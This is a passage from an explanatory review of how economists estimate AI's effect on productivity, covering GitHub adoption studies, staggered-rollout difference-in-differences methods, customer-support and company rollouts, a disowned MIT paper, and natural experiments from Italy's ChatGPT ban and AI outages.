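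To separate these explanations, Demirer and colleagues followed only the people who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. The group stays the same and its members started at nearly the same time, so a change in their gain can be matched to a date. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain declined and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. The earliest autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the period, had no such rise. The researchers conclude that better models caused most of the recovery in the gain from agents.

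The timing is the persuasive part, because practice should raise output gradually and hundreds of people have no obvious reason to become skilled in the same week. Demirer and colleagues also cite a separate finding that people sent 44% more messages to the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 appeared. But people who all started together gain practice as the date advances, so the effects of practice and date can't be fully separated. Practice may also have helped these users get more out of the new model than a beginner would have. The contrast with autocomplete adds little evidence about the role of practice, since accepting or rejecting suggestions takes much less skill than directing an agent.

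These results change how to read a long event study of AI. The product kept improving after people adopted it, so the estimate is for the improving service, not just the original version. A gain that persists for 30 weeks is therefore weaker evidence that the original version has lasting value than it would be for most products.

### From lines of code to finished products

Demirer and colleagues also measured output at several stages between writing code and publishing software. A repository is a project's store of code, and a release is a numbered version that the project publishes for people to use.

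| Change in weeks 21–30 | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | GitHub Pro | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +179% | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +26% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +14% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | −23% | +22% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +4% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +8% | +12% |

The same agents raised output in the same population of developers by 741% or by 20%, depending on what counts as output. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since AI writes code quickly but people still have to review it, fit it together and decide when it is ready.

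They express this in a model where each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage is multiplied by G and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

**[θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort; at zero, it can't. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Given 228% more lines, the formula predicts 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more repositories and 9% more releases, which is close to the autocomplete column. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, unless AI also helped at the later stages. Interactive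 agents raise files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts, as one would expect if they help with more than typing.

The columns for GitHub Pro and Docker weaken this interpretation. Neither product writes code, yet the estimates for both also shrink from about 180% for lines to around 10% for releases, so some of the shrinkage must have another cause. A developer can write many more lines during a busy period without finishing the next release sooner, and a few very large changes can dominate a count of lines. Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to autocomplete, whose gain in lines is not much bigger than GitHub Pro's. They describe the model as highly stylised and its estimates as suggestive, which seems right.

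The estimates in the releases row are also less conclusive than the headline suggests. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, and Docker raised them by 12%. If the two estimates are independent, the 8-point difference is within the margin of error. Estimates for individual tools range from almost nothing for Codex to 38% for Copilot's autonomous agent. So the evidence that agents led people to write more code is much stronger than the evidence that they led people to publish more software.

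Releases are an imperfect measure too. The study counts how many of the projects a developer has recently worked on published a release that week, so contributing to more projects earns a developer credit for more releases, including those that other people prepared. The percentages also exclude most developers, because they cover only those with releases in the weeks before adoption. Outcomes closer to the customer are more meaningful, but they are rarer, slower to appear and harder to attribute to one person.

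The researchers also looked at whether people used the released software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Downloads of new Google Play apps and new Chrome extensions did not increase either.

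This part of the study has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without AI. The extra apps may be poor, or they may be good but compete for a fixed amount of attention or need more than three months to find an audience. The figures do show that we can't assume twice as many apps means twice as much useful software.

Lines of code are the worst of these outcomes for studying AI and productivity. They show the largest gains when developers adopt AI tools, but also the largest false gains when developers adopt products without AI. Commits and pull requests are better measures of whether developers do more work. A firm that wants to know whether AI will help it finish products sooner needs to measure finished products, even though this takes longer and has a wider margin of error.

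### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a much shorter gain from the Cursor editor. The study compared 806 open-source projects that added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that never did, matched on programming language and monthly activity over the previous six months. The trends before adoption passed statistical tests.

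In the first month after adoption, commits rose 55% and the number of lines added grew three- to fivefold. In the second month, commits were up 14.5%, and after that the gain in speed disappeared. Over the whole period after adoption, commits were 2.6% higher, indistinguishable from zero.

He and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that hurried code made later work harder. They estimate that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by about 65%. But complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by far less. The other explanation, which they find highly plausible, is that developers got excited about Cursor, ran into its limits and stopped using it. They report that speed stayed higher in months when someone was still editing the Cursor configuration, but this is weak evidence because people edit a project's configuration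 in months when they are working on the project.

Activity bias could also explain a good part of the initial burst. The matched projects had similar histories, but they weren't necessarily starting something new in the month when the other project adopted Cursor. Demirer and colleagues also found a large jump that faded within two months for Docker, which isn't an AI tool. The Cursor study has no comparable test with a non-AI tool, so we can't tell how much of the first month's gain came from Cursor.

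The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The projects in the Cursor study adopted the tool earlier, when models were weaker. The comparison projects were from the same months and may have used other AI tools, so the study estimates what Cursor added to already common AI use. A configuration file also doesn't show that anyone kept using the editor. Finally, the Cursor study follows projects rather than individual developers. A developer who used AI to start three new projects would count as more productive in the GitHub study, but the original project might show no gain in the Cursor study.

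The Cursor study found lasting increases in two measures of code problems. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, rose by 30%, and a complexity score, which measures how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42%. Both are project totals, so they tend to rise as a project grows. In a separate model that accounts for the codebase's growth, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised the complexity score by about 9%. Most of the deterioration may therefore come from having more code, and a smaller part from AI writing more convoluted code than people do.

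Even the main quality result depends on the statistical method. Projects adopted Cursor in different months, and there are several ways to combine data from staggered adoptions. Using an alternative method in an appendix, He and colleagues estimate changes of −10% in warnings and −4% in complexity, neither distinguishable from zero. They suspect that this method is too imprecise, because many of the monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects, but they also advise caution about the quality findings. The gain in speed was brief under every method, so that result is firmer, though its cause is uncertain.

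The later paper *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied a similar design to autonomous agents. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) summarise its results in *A Few Pages of Markdown*. Projects whose first AI tool was an agent sped up a great deal, while those already using an AI editor gained very little speed. Warnings rose by roughly 18% and complexity by 39% in both groups. The difference in speed gains suggests that an estimate of how much an agent speeds up work depends heavily on what people used before. It could also reflect other differences between the projects, since nobody assigned them their first tool.

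Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then reanalysed the same projects to see whether results differed for those that stored instructions for AI tools alongside their code, such as style rules or notes on how the system fits together. Commits rose by 28–38% after projects adopted agents, whether or not they had such files. But among projects that had started with agents, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and by 27% in those with them.

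Projects with a few pages of instructions for the AI had half the damage, but the instructions may not be the cause. A team that writes down its rules for an AI probably also reviews code carefully, and careful review could keep complexity down without the instructions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say such discipline, or the use of more capable models, may explain part of the gap, and they present the result as a hypothesis. A stronger test would add instructions to randomly chosen projects and leave the others as they were.

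## Staggered rollouts inside companies

Companies rarely give a new tool to everyone on the same day. They might start with one office in March, add a second in May and reach the rest in the autumn. This staggered rollout lets researchers compare the first two offices in April, when the second doesn't have the tool yet but soon will. People in the second office work for the same employer in the same month, which makes them a better comparison group than people who never take up AI.

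A rollout can also reduce activity bias, because people usually don't choose their own start dates. If an employee starts on 4 May because a trainer is free that day, the date is unlikely to coincide with a new project.

How much this helps depends on what decided the order. Lasting differences between teams do little harm, since difference-in-differences subtracts them. The trouble comes from reasons connected with how output was about to change, or with how much a team stood to gain:

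- Pilot teams are often volunteers, and they may put more effort into making the tool work than later teams will.
- An eager manager may ask for early access and push the team harder in the same month, so the estimate includes the effect of the pushing.
- If a firm starts with the sites where it expects the largest gains, the estimate can be right for those sites and too high for the rest.
- If it starts with sites that are having a bad quarter, some of them would have recovered anyway.

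Delays are much more useful to researchers when they result from a shortage of training places rather than a manager's judgement about who is ready.

### How positive effects can average to zero

Even when the order is harmless, the usual statistical method can give the wrong answer. For years, researchers analysed staggered rollouts with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

**output = team constant + period constant + β × tool**

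Here "tool" is 1 in periods when a team has the tool and 0 otherwise. The two constants work like the engineer and week terms in the Microsoft study of Copilot. Researchers read β as the effect of the tool.

Suppose two teams of equal size would both score 100 in every period without the tool. The early team gets the tool in period 2 and the late team gets it in period 3.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
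|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 100 | 110 (has tool) | 130 (has tool) |
| Late team | 100 | 100 | 110 (has tool) |

The tool raised the early team's score by 10 at first and by 30 later, and it raised the late team's score by 10. The average of these three effects is 16.7, but the regression estimate, β, is exactly 0.

Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, proved that β is a weighted average of all the simple two-group comparisons in the data. This example contains two:

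- From period 1 to period 2, the early team's change minus the late team's change is (110 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 10.
- From period 2 to period 3, the late team's change minus the early team's change is (110 − 100) − (130 − 110) = −10.

Each gets half the weight, so they cancel. The comparison from period 2 to period 3 uses the early team as the control group, but that team already has the tool and is still improving because of it. The comparison treats the early team's rise of 20 as what the late team would have done without the tool, which wipes out the late team's real gain. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls this a "forbidden comparison".

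The same result looks stranger when written in terms of the true effects:

β = (1 × 10) − (½ × 30) + (½ × 10) = 0

The largest effect has a negative weight, so if the early team had done even better and reached 140 in period 3, β would have fallen to −5.

The regression does give the right answer if the effect arrives at once and then stays the same, so a constant effect of 10 gives a β of 10. If the effect fades, β is too high. Suppose the early team had gone back to 100 in period 3. The true effects would be 10, 0 and 10, but β would be 15, which is larger than any of them.

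Both errors occur in real data. Goodman-Bacon re-examined a study of how US divorce reforms affected suicide among women, an effect that grew over time. The standard regression gave about 3 fewer suicides per million women, while the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5 fewer. Borusyak and colleagues estimated how much of a tax rebate US households spend, an effect that fades within weeks, and their estimates were about half the size of the earlier ones.

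AI tools are especially exposed to this problem because their effects are unlikely to stay constant, as the changing gains on GitHub suggest.

### What the repaired methods compare

Goodman-Bacon's decomposition is mainly a diagnostic. It lists every two-group comparison with its weight, so a researcher can see how much of an estimate depends on using teams that already have the tool as controls. A rollout in five waves, plus a group that never gets the tool, contains 25 such comparisons. The arithmetic of regression alone gives more weight to large groups and to groups that adopt near the middle of the period.

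*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) sets out a method that avoids the forbidden comparisons. The method estimates a separate effect for each wave at each date, using as controls only teams that don't have the tool yet or never get it. The researcher then averages these effects with weights chosen to suit the question, instead of the weights that the regression produces.

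Borusyak and colleagues get a similar estimate in three steps. They first estimate the team and period constants using only observations without the tool. They then add the constants to predict what each team would have scored without it. Finally, they subtract that prediction from the actual score and average the differences.

In the two-team example, both methods give the correct effect of 10 for the early team in period 2, but no estimate for period 3. Both teams have the tool by then, and as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) points out, no data remain to estimate a period constant. If a third team never got the tool and stayed at 100, both methods would recover all three effects (10, 30 and 10). The standard regression would still give only 10 even with that team, because it would put zero weight on the early team's gain of 30.

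The methods differ in how much history they use. Callaway and Sant'Anna measure each change from the last period before adoption, while Borusyak and colleagues use all the earlier periods. Using more history narrows the margin of error. In the tax rebate data, the other methods had margins 1.5 to 3.5 times as wide as those of Borusyak and colleagues' method. But using more history also requires the groups to have moved in parallel for longer. The basic form of de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method measures only the immediate effect at adoption, according to their survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021).

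These repairs all assume parallel trends, so none of them deals with the order of the rollout. If an eager manager pushes the team harder in the month it gets the tool, their estimates will be as biased as the old regression's. As a rollout nears its end, they also rely increasingly on comparisons with the last few people without the tool, who may be unusual.

### AI suggestions for customer support agents

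The best-known staggered rollout of generative AI took place at a large US company that sells business software. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small businesses by text chat. The AI tool used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, further trained on the company's own chats. It suggested replies and linked to relevant documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

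The rollout took place mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Two employees of the AI supplier ran all the training sessions alongside their other work, and the company had budgeted for a limited number of users. Managers chose who attended each session, but they tended to send members of the same team at different times so that customers would not have to wait. In the average team, 5% of agents had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021.

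Much of the delay therefore came from the training calendar, but the managers' choices mattered too. Agents who later got the tool were already resolving 2.0 customer problems an hour, against 1.7 among those who never got it. Such differences can distort a comparison. If we adjust only for month and location, the tool appears to add 0.47 resolutions an hour. Also adjusting for fixed differences between agents lowers this to 0.37. Adjusting for time in the job as well, since new agents improve quickly anyway, lowers it to 0.30, which is the widely quoted 15% gain over the average of 1.97 before the tool.

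Most of the gain came from speed. Chats were 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems agents resolved hardly changed.

The 15% comes from the standard regression, and the repaired methods give quite different figures.

| Method | Extra resolutions per hour | Gain over 1.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 0.30 | 15% |
| de Chaisemartin–D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 11% |
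| Callaway–Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 25% |
| Sun–Abraham | 0.52 | 26% |
| Borusyak and colleagues | 0.58 | 29% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as similar. All are positive and clearly distinguishable from zero, but the largest is more than twice the smallest. The 11% estimate may be low because its method can leave out everything after the first month. The three higher estimates suggest that the standard regression understated the gain, as in the two-team example. One of them comes from a method by Sun and Abraham that also keeps the waves separate. The tool seems to have helped by somewhere between a tenth and a third.

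In a small pilot in August 2020, the company gave the tool to about half of roughly 50 agents at random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared 22 agents who got the tool with everyone else who didn't have it. The agents with the tool had 0.20 more resolutions an hour. Without the original control group, this comparison loses most of the protection random assignment gave against existing differences between the groups.

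They also tried to get around the managers' choice of agents by replacing each agent's own date with the date when the first member of the agent's team got the tool. The estimated gain rose to 0.55. It should have fallen if managers had inflated the result by picking agents who were about to improve. But a manager who is keen on the tool could still affect both the whole team's date and its output.

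### Who gained, and whether it lasted

Weaker and newer agents gained the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction in the months before they got the tool. With the tool, the lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour. The highest fifth did not resolve significantly more, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing.

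Part of such a pattern can arise by chance. Agents who rank lowest over three months include some who were merely unlucky, and their results will tend to recover without any help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the raw figures for this effect. They found that output rose among both strong and weak agents, with no strong sign that chance was making the groups converge. The objection applies less to the result for new agents, because luck doesn't affect how long someone has worked at a company.

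A likely explanation is that the tool passes on what the best agents already do. The supplier gave extra weight to top performers' chats when training it, so those agents were partly getting their own advice back. The strongest agents followed the suggestions about as often as everyone else, so they weren't just ignoring them. However, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, customer service agents in the lowest fifth followed 39% of AI suggestions, while those in the highest fifth followed only 18%. In a workplace like that, a small gain among strong agents could mean either that the advice didn't help them or that they seldom took it.

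The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady for the five months the data cover. People who got the tool later gained about as much in their first month as those who got it early. This eases the concern that the gain was a novelty effect, although five months is a short time to judge a change in how people do their jobs.

The tool also failed occasionally, for a few minutes to a few hours at a time, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how agents managed without it. Compared with before the rollout, chats were 10–15% shorter when the tool was working and 15–25% shorter when it was down. Agents who had used it for three months did better during outages than those who had used it for one, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

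Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as evidence that agents learned from the tool rather than only relying on it. That fits with the improvement growing over time, but the evidence is weak. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers who wrote in during them may have had different problems. Taken literally, the figures would mean that agents were faster without the tool than with it, which is hard to believe. The agents who followed the tool closely had also chosen to do so, and may have been those most interested in improving.

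### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. He and colleagues followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 for *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The company hit the target in the tenth month. The study's estimates of how much of the increase came from AI range from 14% to more than 100%.

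| Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 2.09× (+109%) | Average pull requests per active developer in April 2026 and in January–April 2025 |
| +42% | The same developers before and after they adopted AI, with one adjustment for the period after the target |
| +22% | The same developers, with a separate adjustment for each calendar month |
| +18% (Callaway–Sant'Anna) | Adopters and developers who had not adopted yet or never did; not statistically significant |
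| +14% (Borusyak and colleagues) | Adopters and a prediction from months without AI; weakly significant |
| 1.46× (+46%) | Adoption plus accumulated use of AI, at April 2026 levels, with an adjustment for each month |

The raw doubling includes the effects of everything that changed at the company over the year. Hiring more productive people doesn't explain it, because the 246 developers who were active at both the start and end of the period increased their output by slightly more than the average. But developers who weren't using AI also opened more pull requests in early 2026. Adjusting for each month separately counts only what adopters gained beyond their colleagues in the same month, and this lowers the estimate from 42% to 22%.

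The estimate falls again when developers who have already adopted the tool are no longer used as controls. For the support agents, by contrast, most of the corrected estimates were higher than the standard one. So a reader who sees only the standard figure for a rollout can't tell whether the correction would raise or lower it.

He and colleagues reply that the stricter methods understate AI's effect. Output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, among people with and without AI, and these methods count that shared rise as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI. They think this leaves out part of AI's effect, which they say grows with use.

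The reply is only partly persuasive. Growth alone shouldn't bias methods designed for effects that change over time. These methods would understate AI's contribution if AI also caused the non-adopters' improvement, and there is some evidence that it did. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the usage logs, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Automated AI review also covered everyone's code, whether or not they used AI to write it. But the non-adopters may have improved for other reasons, such as pressure to meet the target. Few non-adopters were left by the end, so any estimate for early 2026 is fragile.

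The gain also did not clearly grow with time. He and colleagues applied the method of Borusyak and colleagues month by month and found gains of 14% one month after adoption, 22% after three months, 16% after six and 21% after nine. The last two estimates were not statistically significant.

He and colleagues' preferred figure of 1.46×, however, depends mostly on a link between output and the number of AI-written lines a developer had accumulated by the previous month. On the model's logarithmic scale, adoption itself accounts for less than a third of the gain, and accumulated use accounts for the rest. The link has the same problem as comparisons between heavy and light users, because productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster. They acknowledge this and say they trust the direction of the link more than its size. Other reasonable ways of measuring accumulated use give gains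 between 1.40× and 1.59×.

They conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by somewhere between about 1.5, if none of the shared rise came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did. Even the lower end looks too high, because it assumes that the link with accumulated use is causal. Without that assumption, the stricter estimates would be consistent with a gain of less than 20%. There is fairly good evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests, but only weak evidence of how much.

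Conditions at the company also favoured finding a large effect, because it did not cap spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

At this company, AI users gained no more than non-users after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, or after two other releases. This conflicts with the GitHub data, where the gain among early users of Claude Code jumped after the Opus 4.5 release. The company test was weak, because only 36 developers had any month without AI after the last of the three releases, and it could not detect an improvement that reached everyone. The effect of a new model is hard to measure once nearly everybody uses AI.

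### Gaming the target, and the cost to reviewers

A public target gives people a reason to raise the pull request count without doing more work, most obviously by splitting one change into several small ones. But He and colleagues found that pull requests got larger. The median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes also rose more than pull requests as a whole, so the extra pull requests weren't mostly routine chores. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers produced 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes per person, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

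Longer hours explain little of the rise. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of it. The count also barely moved when the company announced the target, which is when a response to pressure would probably have shown up.

These checks make crude gaming unlikely, but they don't show that the extra code was useful. Bigger pull requests may just contain wordier code. With an adjustment for each month, adoption had no clear effect on the number of lines developers changed. The sorting into features and fixes relied largely on titles, which AI tools write in a more consistent format than people do.

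The load on each reviewer also doubled, because the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

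AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. The share of changes that the team later reversed didn't rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These results can't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands well.

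The extra reviewing may also have inflated the productivity estimate by taking up non-adopters' time, although AI review may have saved them time instead. The study can't separate these effects, and a count of merged pull requests doesn't include the time spent reviewing them.

### A rollout study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper whose design seemed almost ideal. It described a large company that gave its materials scientists an AI tool for proposing new compounds, with teams getting access in waves and in random order. Random order would remove the worry that teams with eager managers or at promising sites got the tool first. The outcomes were also much closer to what people care about than lines of code are. The paper covered more than 1,000 researchers and reported 44% more new materials, 39%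 more patent filings and 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be*.

The paper was very influential before any journal had accepted it. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*.

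On 16 May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT disowned the paper. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the site where the student had posted it, and said that the student was no longer at the university. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings. They said they spoke out because the paper was affecting discussions and projections about AI's effect on science.

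MIT did not publish what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy law, so no one can correct the reported gains with a better method. The gains should carry no weight as evidence, and any forecast that used them should be discounted to the extent that it relied on them.

The checks used in this kind of research couldn't have protected readers from invented data. Testing for parallel trends, using a repaired estimator and comparing early and late waves can help show whether AI caused a difference in the records, but all three depend on the records being sound. Someone who invented data could make the trends before adoption perfectly flat and the effects as large as they liked.

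Readers of company studies usually have to take the data on trust, because firms won't release them and often stay anonymous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not name the firm they studied, and He and colleagues published their analysis code but could not share the company's records. These limits are no reason to suspect either study, but they make a similar result from another company, with different researchers handling the data, more useful than another statistical check on the same records.

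## Bans, outages and eligibility rules

A natural experiment relies on an outside event that changes people's access to AI, such as a regulator blocking a chatbot, a server failing, or a supplier giving a tool free to everyone above some cut-off. Users don't choose the event or its date, whereas in a company rollout somebody at the firm usually has a say in who gets AI first. A change in users' work at the time of the event is therefore unlikely to come from a new project or an eager manager. We can attribute the change to AI if the event affected their work only by changing their use of AI.

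### From an event to an effect

Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 developers use an AI tool on a normal day. The tool goes down. Of the 60, 20 switch to another supplier and 40 work without AI, and the firm's output that day is 2% below normal. The 20 who switched still had AI and the other 40 never used it, so the whole loss came from the 40 who went without. If everyone normally produces about the same amount, those 40 lost 5% each on average. In general,

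**effect of AI = change in average output ÷ change in the share of people using AI**

which here is −2% ÷ −0.40 = 5%. Economists call the event an instrument and the result an instrumental-variable estimate.

The 5% applies only to people whose AI use changed because of the event. It doesn't cover the 40 who never used AI or the 20 who switched to another supplier. Those 20 may well benefit most from AI, which would explain why they had a second supplier ready.

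A researcher who doesn't know how much AI use changed can report only the 2%. This dilution may partly explain the smaller gains from natural experiments in the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

Dividing by the change in AI use also magnifies errors. If the outage had also slowed the firm's internet connection, and that had reduced output by 1%, the true effect of AI would be 2.5%, half the estimate. If the event had changed AI use by only 5 points, the same 1% loss would have added 20 points to the estimate. An event that barely changes AI use is therefore a poor instrument, even when its timing is random.

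### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians lost access until 28 April. Economists compared Italian developers on GitHub with developers in other European countries and got three different results. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that output fell by about half. Its replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no overall change. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of 6.4%.

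| | Users | Comparison countries | Time after the ban | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | 2 working days | Software releases down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days | No overall change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 weeks | Repositories, commits and pull requests down 6.4% |

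The 50% figure covers only releases by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these developers published a release on a given day, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. The data contain roughly 960 such Italian developers, so the estimate amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. Their broader output didn't change by a statistically significant amount.

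Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that developers had lost time trying to get around the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Italians searched Google much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor bridges, which also get around blocking, rose by about 9% over the week. If this explanation is right, the fall in output measures the disruption of evading a ban rather than the effect of losing AI.

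In the 2024 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky measured whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. Overall, Italians were slightly more likely to do so after the ban, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Users who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, whom they treat as less experienced, were about 8% more likely to be active and had more of their proposed changes accepted. More experienced users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), though this result was only weakly significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been holding less experienced users back with its mistakes, or simply distracting them.

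The study had no data on who used ChatGPT, so nobody can divide the change in developers' activity by the change in AI use. The ban may not have changed AI use much, since GitHub Copilot still worked and guides to getting around the ban soon appeared online. The overall result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9% in how likely developers were to be active. If the ban cut the share of these developers using AI by 20 percentage points, a fall of 4% would mean that those who lost it became about 20% less likely to be active. Finding no overall change is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT was useless to them.

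By the same arithmetic, the 6.4% fall looks rather large. If 20% of Italian developers stopped using AI, each would have had to lose about 32% of their output to produce that fall, more than the 26% gain in the Copilot field experiments. That is possible, but ChatGPT was only four months old and developers could get around the ban.

Bonabi and colleagues also found that beginners lost the most output, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners produced more. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show an effect on software projects, which go through cycles of design, coding and testing. Slow effects can appear over a longer period, but so can other differences between the countries.

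Another of their results suggests that such differences did appear. They report that restoring ChatGPT raised knowledge sharing, such as reviewing colleagues' code, by 9.6%. But their equation, as written, compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had access in both periods. If only access mattered, the estimate should be close to zero. Perhaps the publicity brought in new users, or perhaps something unrelated changed in Italy.

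Neither team's margin of error accounts for this kind of national change, because both teams calculate it as if the main uncertainty came from differences between individual developers. The estimate looks precise because it covers tens of thousands of developers, but there was only one ban, and anything else that happened in Italy that month could have affected all the Italian developers together.

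Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the ban lowered the market value of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI by about 9% relative to less exposed ones. This is evidence of what investors expected, and they may have been reacting to the prospect of stricter regulation as well as to a month without ChatGPT, so it can't be converted into an effect on workers' output.

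### When AI services go down

The ban happened once, in one country, but AI services fail often. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted 709 failures between January 2025 and October 2026 that lasted from one hour to a day and affected developers' access to models from 17 AI companies. With so many failures, an unrelated event that coincides with one of them matters less.

The usual method is to compare an outage with the same hours on ordinary days. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* takes 21 full ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024, and compares trading in each stock during the outage with trading in the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. This controls for differences between stocks and for the usual changes in trading over the day, but not for anything else unusual about the day of the outage.

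Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just published news. Investors probably want more help with reading when there is news, so the result is decent evidence that a good number of them used ChatGPT for work. It doesn't show that ChatGPT made them more productive, because higher trading volume doesn't necessarily mean better trading decisions.

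Estimates from people affected by an outage are much weaker evidence. The headline of NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* came from one startup founder's guess about an outage in February 2026. The article mentions more than 4,700 error reports, which show that many people noticed the outage but not how much work they lost.

Wu looked for effects on software by studying people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions). The record shows when someone publishes a new program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could measure building software separately from running it.

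On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts publishing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was at 82% the next day, 66% after two days and 123% after three. Over the four days, the total was about 15% below usual, with a margin of error from almost zero to 31%. Wu suggests that an outage delays programs in final testing on the day itself and delays those still being written by a couple of days, after which developers catch up.

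A general internet failure would probably have affected these people's other activities too. But the number of accounts publishing any kind of program, most of them unrelated to trading, was 94% of its usual level, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Existing programs also kept making arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences, at the normal rate. Accounting for outages at cloud computing companies barely changed the result.

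One check was less successful. Liquidations, in which programs seize and sell a borrower's collateral after its value falls too far, ran at a quarter to a half of their normal rate during outages. Wu doubts that the loss of AI caused this and leaves it unexplained. The outages may have happened to fall in calm markets. If so, people may also have had less reason to publish new trading programs on those days, and the loss of AI would explain less of the fall in new programs.

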